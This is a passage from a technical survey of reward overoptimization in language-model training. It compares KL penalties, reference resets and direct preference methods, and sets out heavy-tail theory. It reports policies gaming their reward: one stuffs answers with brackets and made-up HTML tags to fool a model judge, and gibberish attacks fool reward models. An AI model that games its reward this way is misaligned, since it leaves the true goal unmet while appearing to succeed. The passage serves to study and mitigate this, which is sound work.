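Gradient regularization beat the fixed KL penalty in all three of those 1.5B repetitions. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, but worse than the fixed penalty in the other two. On the summarization task, however, the best of four gradient regularization strengths gave Pythia 1B a win rate of 58.4% in a test with one random seed, compared with 62.2% for the fixed penalty and 78.1% for resets. The conditions may not have been identical, but the comparison suggests that the best method depends on the task.

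### Rule-based rewards and model judges

The penalty's value depends heavily on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with two kinds of reward. In the first, a program checked the answer and its format. In the second, the program checked only the format, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer, scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

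| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program's reward, the KL penalty slowed learning without a compensating benefit. The 0.5B policy performed 7.9 percentage points worse with the penalty, while the 1.5B policy performed almost the same. The researchers used β = 0.05 without tuning it for this task, so a smaller weight might have done less harm.

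With the model judge, the penalty prevented a collapse in accuracy. The unpenalized 1.5B policy ended at 1.9%, far below its starting point, while the penalized policy reached 55.5%. In the 0.5B experiment, the unpenalized policy learned to add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose sharply as true accuracy fell.

The experiment compares policies at the end of training, so the collapse is not evidence against the equivalence between KL penalties and early stopping. In the 0.5B run, true accuracy peaked early, and stopping there would have avoided much of the loss of accuracy. The 1.5B results also come from single runs. The experiment still shows the danger of training for a fixed time with an exploitable judge and no restraint.

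Even a program that checks answers correctly can direct training toward the wrong goal. In the GSM8K experiments, a response could earn up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format. The 0.5B policy trained without a penalty optimized mainly for format. It followed the format slightly better than the policy trained with gradient regularization, but its answers were less accurate.

On MATH, a harder set of problems, an unpenalized 1.5B policy kept improving somewhat on the easiest questions after 250 updates but got worse on harder ones. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2%, then fell to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, it rose to 16.2%. These losses are much smaller than the collapse with the model judge. They come from how the reward balances the things it measures, since the program did not mark wrong answers as correct.

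### Why many reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

The math results help explain why many developers removed the KL penalty when they began training models to reason. If a program can check the answer, the reward has fewer errors for the policy to exploit, but the penalty still slows learning. Computing it also requires running the reference policy on every response. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open model families from 2025, as examples trained without the penalty. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open training recipes from early 2025, also omitted it.

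Some developers kept the penalty in a modified form. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for unusually long training on reasoning, resets the reference policy when the reward stops improving. According to Ackermann and colleagues, its developers introduced resets because the KL term eventually overwhelmed the reward. If resets helped only by preventing this, a smaller β should have worked equally well, but it did not on the summarization task.

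A policy trained without a KL penalty may not keep moving away from its starting point. In his lecture, Lambert presents a run in which OLMo-2-7B trained on checkable rewards with β = 0 for about a million responses. Its KL divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept rising. Lambert also cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to find solutions relatively close in KL to the original model, even without a penalty.

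The trend has continued in models trained to use tools. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", according to their 2026 report, which Lambert quotes. In TMax, a recipe Lambert helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

Sources disagree about whether Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say that its developers kept one for stability, while Lambert says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. They may be defining "KL penalty" differently, since a recipe can penalize movement from the most recent policy, which restrains each update, without penalizing total movement from a fixed starting point.

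Lambert argues that drift from the policy that generated the training responses has become the more urgent problem for agents. A task may take more than 20 turns, and the policy may change before the agent finishes. The generation software can also assign slightly different probabilities to a response than the training software does. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

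The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 therefore exclude the training signal from tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two versions of the policy. Like PPO's clipping, these limits stabilize individual updates but do not cap how far the policy moves in total. They were designed to solve a problem other than overoptimization, so their success with checkable rewards is little evidence that a developer can safely drop the KL penalty when training against a learned reward model.

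## Overoptimization in methods that train directly on preferences

Direct preference methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, and most of their losses come from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF. Their policies still improve and then get worse, often before the first epoch ends. One reason is that these losses restrain the policy less than an explicit KL penalty would.

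### From the penalized optimum to a preference loss

The best-known direct method is DPO (direct preference optimization), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the penalized optimum. They started from the earlier formula for the reward in terms of the best policy, r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on score differences, so β log Z, which is the same for both responses to a prompt, cancels. The probability that a person prefers the chosen response is then σ(βΔ), where

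Δ = log[π*(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π*(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and minimizes −log σ(βΔ). This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], called the implicit reward, as the score. One network acts as both policy and reward model, and training requires no sampling or reinforcement learning.

The margin Δ starts at zero and grows as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Two other methods, IPO and SLiC, apply different losses to the same margin. The table shows the loss for one pair as the margin grows.

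| Method | Loss | βΔ = 0 | βΔ = 1 | βΔ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (βΔ − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling however large the margin Δ becomes. The updates get smaller because DPO weights each one by σ(−βΔ), which drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 when βΔ is 3 but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the policy degenerate.

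This matters most when people always prefer the same response, or appear to because the dataset records only one judgment of each pair. The margin that best fits such data is infinite for every β, so β cannot hold the policy near the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) as an alternative in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. It maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's responses, minus a KL penalty, instead of maximizing a Bradley–Terry score. The resulting squared loss is lowest at Δ = 1/β and rises beyond that point. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that a separately trained reward model is, in practice, an important source of regularization, which DPO loses by not training one.

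SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) stops widening the margin once it reaches 1/β but does not reduce a margin that is already larger. The original version, in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), compares the log probabilities of the two responses without subtracting the reference policy's log probabilities. It keeps the policy near its starting point by also training it to imitate good responses. The version in the table, which later comparisons use, includes the reference policy.

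### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Overoptimization needs a slightly different definition for these methods, because training does not maximize a fixed proxy reward and the policy is by construction always optimal for its own implicit reward. Researchers can instead look for response quality falling while the KL divergence rises and the loss keeps improving. Rafailov and colleagues had left open how overoptimization would show up in DPO.

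Zhao and colleagues saw an early sign of overoptimization in SLiC when they trained a 770-million-parameter summarization policy directly on human preference pairs. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. They therefore used a separate 11-billion-parameter ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, which is a form of early stopping. The ranking model preferred that checkpoint's summaries to the human-written ones 82.9% of the time, compared with 45.0% before training. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the same model both picked the checkpoint and judged it. When they instead trained on the starting policy's own summaries, which the ranking model had sorted into better and worse, the length leveled off and the win rate was 86.2%. They suspected that the growing length came from responses in the human preference data that other models had written.

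*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* measured the problem systematically in 2024. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and saved four intermediate copies of each policy. GPT-4 then judged whether the policy's summaries of 256 new prompts were better than the dataset's, and the researchers used these judgments in place of a gold reward.

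With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a small β, which lets the policy move far from the reference model, reached their best win rate after training on only about 25% of the data, then declined while KL kept rising. With 256 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between runs mean little, but the rise and fall appeared across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogue data.

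Ordinary overfitting is probably not the main explanation for the early peak, because a policy that has seen a quarter of the data once has not trained repeatedly on the same pairs. A second pass can still make the policy much worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on the same summarization task, and its win rate against the starting model fell well below 50% during the second pass.

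IPO overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC in the 2024 experiment, and with the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no overoptimization. But it also reached lower KL at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from staying closer to the reference model. A developer could get some of the same benefit by using DPO with a larger β or a shorter run.

Larger policies also overoptimized less. The 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further from its reference policy at a given β and began to overoptimize almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference in RLHF, but that a larger reward model reduced overoptimization. The two results are compatible because in a direct method, a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

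The scaling law from RLHF fits these win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL, and about as well as a quadratic in d. The researchers fitted the law both to the final policies from runs with different β and to a larger set that included the intermediate copies. If lowering β and training for longer move a policy along the same curve, one formula should describe both, but the experiment did not compare the two at equal KL.

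### Length and held-out accuracy

Length bias could plausibly explain the overoptimization, because people's preferences in such data favor longer responses and DPO amplifies this bias. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction. This changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but the policy still overoptimized, perhaps even more severely. At low KL, it did worse than the policy trained without the correction.

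They also measured how well length alone explained variation in the implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation for smaller models, and also when β kept the policy close to the reference policy. They suggest that a policy relies more on simple features of the data when it has limited capacity or can't move far from the reference policy. A stronger KL constraint may therefore keep a policy closer to the reference while leaving it more dependent on a crude cue such as length.

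The implicit reward's accuracy in ranking new pairs of responses was not a reliable sign of overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO policies of the same size, accuracy did not predict the win rate. Training loss did not predict it any better. Accuracy measures how well the policy ranks existing responses, whereas the win rate depends on the responses it writes itself.

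### What the loss leaves free

All three losses depend on the policy only through Δ, so they compare only the two responses in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains only one comparison, between the first two. Two very different policies can then have the same loss.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss (β = 1) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
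| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Policy B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.10 | 1.34 |

Both trained policies make the preferred response ten times as probable as the rejected one, so Δ is log 10 in each case. But policy B rarely gives the preferred response. It gives the unseen response 94.5% of the time, regardless of that response's quality. The IPO and SLiC losses do not distinguish the two policies either.

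An explicit KL penalty would distinguish them, because policy B's divergence is 0.97 nats higher. RLHF would choose policy B only if the reward model scored the unseen response highly enough to offset the extra penalty. In DPO, policy B itself implies such a score. With β = 1, its implicit reward is 3.6 points higher for the unseen response than for the preferred one, although no data support this difference.

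DPO's derivation does not rule out policy B because the loss identifies the penalized optimum only if the comparisons link all the responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single best policy when every response has some chance of being sampled for a comparison, but a real dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already objected that DPO and IPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves, so the KL regularization fails when the data impose too few constraints.

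*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* makes the argument general by treating DPO as a regression. The unknowns are the log ratios between the trained and reference policies, one for each possible pair of prompt and response. Each comparison constrains the difference between two unknowns. There are far more unknowns than constraints, so many solutions fit equally well. The paper proves that, under conditions that conflicting preferences can satisfy, infinitely many optimal solutions give probability to responses outside the data. In its simplest example, there are three possible responses, and two labels disagree about which of the first two is better. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two has the lowest possible loss, and so does a policy that always gives the third.

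To test whether training finds such solutions, the researchers built a small decision tree in which a policy makes a series of three-way choices, much as a language model chooses one token after another. A small neural network first learned from three example sequences and then from a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that appeared in neither training stage. The probability of both sequences in the preference pair could fall considerably. The pattern was similar for β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although results varied a lot between repeated DPO runs. Because a single comparison is extremely little data, the experiment shows that this drift can happen but doesn't measure how large it is in a language model.

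### Why training drifts toward unseen responses

The freedom in the loss explains why policy B is possible, but not why training would move toward it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer a reason. Near the start of training, where Δ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

0.69 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

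The second term pushes the margin up, and the third, squared term restrains it. If the responses came from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the loss would contain a KL penalty. But the responses come from a fixed dataset, so once the policy has moved away from the reference policy, the squared term restrains it only on responses that the reference policy tends to produce. Part of its gradient also lowers the probability of the chosen and rejected responses together. Because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other responses rises by the same amount.

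The researchers checked this in an example with four possible responses and β between 0.05 and 1. When β was large and the policy stayed close to its reference, the squared term pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as a true KL penalty. As β fell, the directions quickly diverged, and at small β the squared term could even work against the penalty. DPO therefore restrains the policy least when the policy has moved furthest from its reference and most needs restraint.

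Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, proved that a general form of DPO, with enough samples, minimizes KL(π*‖π), which averages over the optimum's responses. RLHF with a KL penalty instead minimizes KL(π‖π*), as shown earlier, which averages over the policy's own responses. Both divergences are zero when the policy equals π*, but a real network usually cannot match π* exactly. Minimizing KL(π*‖π) then makes the policy spread its probability over everything π* might produce, even if that makes poor responses more likely. In one of their examples, DPO gave too much probability to responses that were rare under the reference policy.

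Their alternative, EXO (efficient exact optimization), trains on the same pairs but minimizes the divergence in the same direction as RLHF. When the task was writing positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward, EXO scored higher than DPO at the same KL. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred EXO's output to the dataset's chosen summary 55.0% of the time, compared with 30.5% for DPO. The main comparison used the same settings for both methods, which may have suited one better than the other. Still, the higher gold reward at equal KL is evidence that the form of the loss matters, and that DPO gets less gold reward than it could at a given KL.

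### Falling probabilities and warning signs

In the three-response example, policy B lowers the probability of the preferred response from 0.40 to 0.05. Similarly, in real training the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall while the margin between them grows. This looks like a fault, and several developers, including those of Llama 3.1, add a supervised loss to keep chosen responses probable.

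A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not necessarily harmful, however. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on these responses before running DPO. If the reference policy produces responses like them, their average log ratio is approximately −KL(π_ref‖π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as the policy moves away from the reference. In the 2024 Pythia experiments, win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less probable, and declined only after their probability had fallen past a certain point.

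Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in larger models. They trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, with six settings for each. The two datasets were UltraFeedback, a public collection with 62,600 training pairs, and a private collection of more than 100,000. They used a separate reward model to compare the policies' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

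The best policies usually fell in the middle of the range, rather than at the top, both in the probability they gave the better responses and in the margin between better and worse responses. With DPO and IPO, very large margins were associated with worse answers, especially after 1,000 training steps. Policies that kept the better responses more probable did better on factual questions, while policies with somewhat lower probabilities wrote more varied text and did better on open-ended prompts. A supervised loss on the better responses had little effect on quality unless it changed their probability, and raising that probability too far could make the policy worse.

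Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that a developer can compute without any new judgments. The first uses the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly among them. Early in DPO or IPO training, the gap in probability between the tokens of the better responses and other tokens narrows, so entropy rises and the text becomes more varied. If training continues, other tokens become more probable and begin to dominate, so entropy falls. Answer quality often peaked at about the point where entropy began to fall.

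The second sign is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which means the policy is sampling unlikely tokens more often. This can make the text random and even cause the model to switch languages in the middle of an answer. With the hinge loss, this total probability fell as the answers got worse, but entropy kept rising, so the first sign would not have revealed the decline.

These signs are more useful than held-out accuracy, but a developer would need to watch both signs, since each appeared with different losses. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy drops below a threshold, but they identified the signs by comparing curves from their own experiments and did not test a fixed threshold on new runs. The entropy sign also may not work in RLHF, because Gao and colleagues said that entropy typically falls steadily during PPO training, so a fall there would not mark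 the peak.

### Adjusting the penalty for each pair

Two methods from 2025 keep the KL-based loss but change how strongly each pair affects training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which gives each pair its own β. The method checks whether a policy trained with a slightly different β would separate the two responses more clearly.

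Training extra policies to find out would be expensive, so ε-DPO estimates them. The penalized optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so dividing β by 1 + ε moves the log probabilities further from the reference policy by the same factor, apart from normalization. The method applies this rule to each token's scores. It estimates the policy for the smaller β as

(1 + ε) × current scores − ε × reference scores,

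and the policy for the larger β, β/(1 − ε), by reversing the sign of ε. DPO already computes both sets of scores, so this requires no further runs of either model.

The method then compares the log ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's under the three policies. If the ratio rises steadily as β gets smaller, the method uses the smaller β for that pair in the update. If the ratio rises steadily as β gets larger, it uses the larger β. Otherwise β does not change. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, for example, the options are about 0.099, 0.100 and 0.101. After each update, the batch's average β becomes the new starting value, so small adjustments can accumulate. Lee and colleagues found that the policy tended to be less sure about the pairs assigned a larger β. In DPO a larger β also scales up the update, so these pairs have more influence on training.

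The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard each use a model judge to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 26.2% |
| IPO | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% |
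| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% |

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ε-DPO scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 26.8% for DPO. Its gain on Arena-Hard was smaller, from 16.3% to 17.2%, and SLiC-HF scored higher, at 18.9%. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gains. A method that resists overoptimization does not necessarily produce the best policy. IPO overoptimized less than DPO in the Pythia experiments but scored below it on both benchmarks with the Llama model.

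A second experiment gives some evidence on whether ε-DPO raises the frontier, which benchmark scores do not show. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data with four values of β and had a preference model judge the results. The best ε-DPO policy beat the best DPO policy. They also tested TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training. It moved the policy further than DPO or ε-DPO and performed worse than ε-DPO at the same KL. Reference resets had substantially improved most of the summarization policies that Ackermann and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, so the value of resets seems to depend on the training method.

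ε-DPO still computes its loss only on the pairs in the dataset. Changing β for a pair changes the margin that training aims for, but it leaves policies A and B in the earlier example with equal losses.

### Reducing the weight of pairs the policy has left behind

The method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, IS-DPO, addresses the mismatch between the dataset and the current policy. It uses importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating an average over one distribution from samples of another. IS-DPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

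[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] × [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)],

the product of the two density ratios. Responses that the current policy would produce more often than the reference policy count for more, and those it would produce less often count for less. If the reference policy can produce every response that the current policy can, the weighted average is the same as if the pairs had come from the current policy. The squared term in the loss then acts as a true KL penalty. A few pairs with enormous weights could dominate training, so the researchers cap the weight. The best cap in their tests was about 2.7.

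In the three-response example, the pair's weight is 1 at the start, 0.16 under policy A and 0.0016 under policy B. As probability moves to the unseen response, the pair's effect shrinks until training on it almost stops. The average density ratio did fall during the researchers' runs. They describe the effect of IS-DPO's penalty as "akin to the early stopping phenomenon", nearly the same phrase that Gao and colleagues used for the KL penalty in RLHF. Unlike ordinary early stopping, IS-DPO can stop training on one pair while continuing on another, and it needs no evaluation data to decide when.

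The researchers tested IS-DPO by training Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two passes through the data. They used a gold reward model to label the data and judge the results. The other methods typically reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. At β = 0.01, all of them overoptimized except χPO, which adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. IS-DPO's KL leveled off at about 30 nats (√KL ≈ 5.5), and its win rate stayed flat or kept improving. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and reached a higher win rate. The researchers conclude that it gains more quality per unit of KL.

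They also trained the methods for one pass at β = 0.05 on two other datasets. The first two columns of the table show win rates against the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, as judged by a reward model and by GPT-4. The last two show results after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Reward model | GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
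| DPO with a supervised loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO came first on three of the four measures, though its lead over plain DPO was only about three percentage points on the dialogue data. Plain DPO beat the other three remedies when GPT-4 was the judge. The length correction came second according to the reward model and last according to GPT-4, so the ranking depends heavily on the judge. The AlpacaEval scores are far below those for ε-DPO because the experiments started from different models, so the gap does not show which remedy is better.

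The table compares policies after a full pass through the data, by which time plain DPO had passed its peak on the summarization task. If the same happened on the dialogue data, some of IS-DPO's three-point lead may come from avoiding the later decline, and a DPO run stopped at its best point might have matched it. The weight also only reduces the updates that cause drift. It does not correct a policy that has already shifted probability to unseen responses, because the dataset contains no examples of those responses to train on.

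## How a small KL divergence can still permit a large loss

Direct preference methods lack an explicit KL penalty, but even an exact one lets a policy move a little probability to responses that were almost impossible before, with very little penalty. The penalty for a response depends on the logarithm of its density ratio (the trained policy's probability over the reference policy's). Raising a response's probability to 1% from one in 100 million adds only about twice the penalty of raising it from one in 100,000.

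### A rare response with an enormous score

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain type of response a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. All other responses score about zero. Training raises the probability of the rare type to 1% and scales the others down in proportion. This adds 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is

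0.01 × log(0.01/0.00000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99) ≈ 0.138 − 0.010 = 0.128 nats.

Suppose a policy gives a particular response 1% of the time, a million times as often as the reference model does. The natural logarithm of that ratio is only 13.8, and the KL divergence weights it by the 1% probability, so the response adds only about 0.14 nats.

For the same KL divergence, the effect on gold reward depends on what the response is. If it is harmless gibberish with a gold reward of zero, the policy is no better than the reference policy, although its proxy reward has risen by 100. If the response does serious harm and has a gold reward of −10,000, the average gold reward falls by 100.

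Best-of-n sampling shows how poorly KL measures this danger. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, 46 times as much, but cannot make any response more than 1,000 times as probable. The rare type reaches a probability of only 1 in 100,000 and adds 0.1 to the average proxy reward.

Raising the penalty weight β does not help much. Under the exponential formula for the penalized optimum, β must be about 724 to hold the rare type to 1% of responses. At β = 434, the optimal policy produces the rare type 99% of the time. But at β = 724, a one-point advantage in proxy reward raises the probability of one ordinary response relative to another by only 0.14%, so the policy would learn almost nothing else.

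### Rewards with heavy tails

The same calculation works for a range of scores. Suppose the proxy reward follows a power law under the reference policy, exceeding t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises this probability to 1/√t without changing the relative probabilities of the responses above t.

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability | Added proxy reward (at least) | KL (nats) |
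|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0027 |

As the threshold rises, the proxy reward grows without bound and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. In this case, no KL limit, however strict, caps the proxy reward.

A policy can gain a large score at a small KL divergence whenever extreme scores are common enough under the reference policy. To gain M points from responses that score t, the policy must give them a probability of M/t. If their reference probability is q, this adds at most about (M/t) × log(1/q) to the KL divergence. As t increases, that bound shrinks to zero if log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, which means that q falls more slowly than any exponential. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed. For the power law q = 1/t², log(1/q) is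 only 2 log t. For a normal distribution, log(1/q) grows roughly with the square of t, so extreme scores are too rare for the policy to gain M points from them at a small KL divergence.

KL divergence limits the gain in proxy reward when the reward's tails are light enough. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the earlier bound for normally distributed rewards, a gain of at most σ√(2 KL), also holds for any reward whose tails are no heavier than the normal distribution's. A divergence of 0.128 nats then allows a gain of at most about half a standard deviation.

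*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives the exact gain in proxy reward at the penalized optimum as β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. For normally distributed rewards, the two divergences are equal and the gain reaches that bound. In the rare-response example, the divergences sum to only 0.138 nats, but β is 724, so the gain is 100.

### What the theorems prove

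In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso treat proxy reward as the sum of gold reward and an error. They prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response, and a policy that chooses one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over responses.

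They also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity approaches its value under the reference policy as KL approaches zero. If the error makes proxy reward heavy-tailed while gold reward is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but no more gold reward than the reference policy. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The name is too strong for the result, which is that training fails to improve the policy, not that it makes the policy much worse. A large loss at low KL requires gold reward to have a heavy lower tail, as in the example of the rare harmful response. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper also finds that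 the outcome depends on the tail of the difference between the measure and the goal.

The outlook is much better when gold reward and error are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if gold reward also has no upper limit, the gold reward of the penalized optimum grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

The researchers reach similar conclusions for a different kind of optimization, which selects at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average gold reward back to its starting value. This happens because a very high proxy reward is then more likely to come from a very large error than from a good response with a moderate error.

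In a simulation of best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536, gold reward kept rising when the error was normally distributed. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, gold reward began to fall when n reached roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose much above zero.

### The tails of real reward models

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 2 7B-chat and scored them with Starling. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but the tests did not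 settle whether that tail was heavy in the strict sense.

Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's texts, but Llama's probability of writing it was around e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 points at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, whereas the policy in the rare-response example gained 100 points at 0.128 nats.

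These results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. But light-tailed, independent errors should not produce such falls either. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on gold reward, so that the responses the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. In the earlier example with three responses, no score exceeds 2, but gold reward falls because the most overrated response is also the worst. Kwa and colleagues also allow that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had them even if the open models do not.

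*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) partly supports the first of these possibilities. It describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning to search for high scores. The attack converts the policy's tokens into different ones before scoring, so the search isn't limited to readable language. It found gibberish that reward models scored extremely highly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this attack against an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a KL penalty in place, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The attack proves that extreme scores exist, but not that an ordinary reference policy would produce text with such scores often enough for the theorem to apply, because the conversion turns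 the policy's normal sentences into gibberish before the reward model receives them.

Zhang and colleagues also made a proxy's tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At a power of 8, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561, but the ranking of responses does not change. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty (β = 1). With the transformed scores, gold reward rose and then collapsed as KL increased, and the gap between proxy and gold reward became clearer at higher powers. Since the rankings were identical, the size of the scores must have caused the difference. Some of the effect may come from the penalty being weaker relative to the larger scores, rather than from the shape of the tail.

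### Objections to the heavy-tail argument

A developer can remove a heavy tail by bounding the reward of each response. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes PAR, a method whose reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that a response beats a reference response. That probability lies between 0 and 1, so raising a rare response's probability to 1% would add at most 0.01 to the average reward. This is a strong objection to the heavy-tail argument for learned reward models, because their raw scores have no natural scale.

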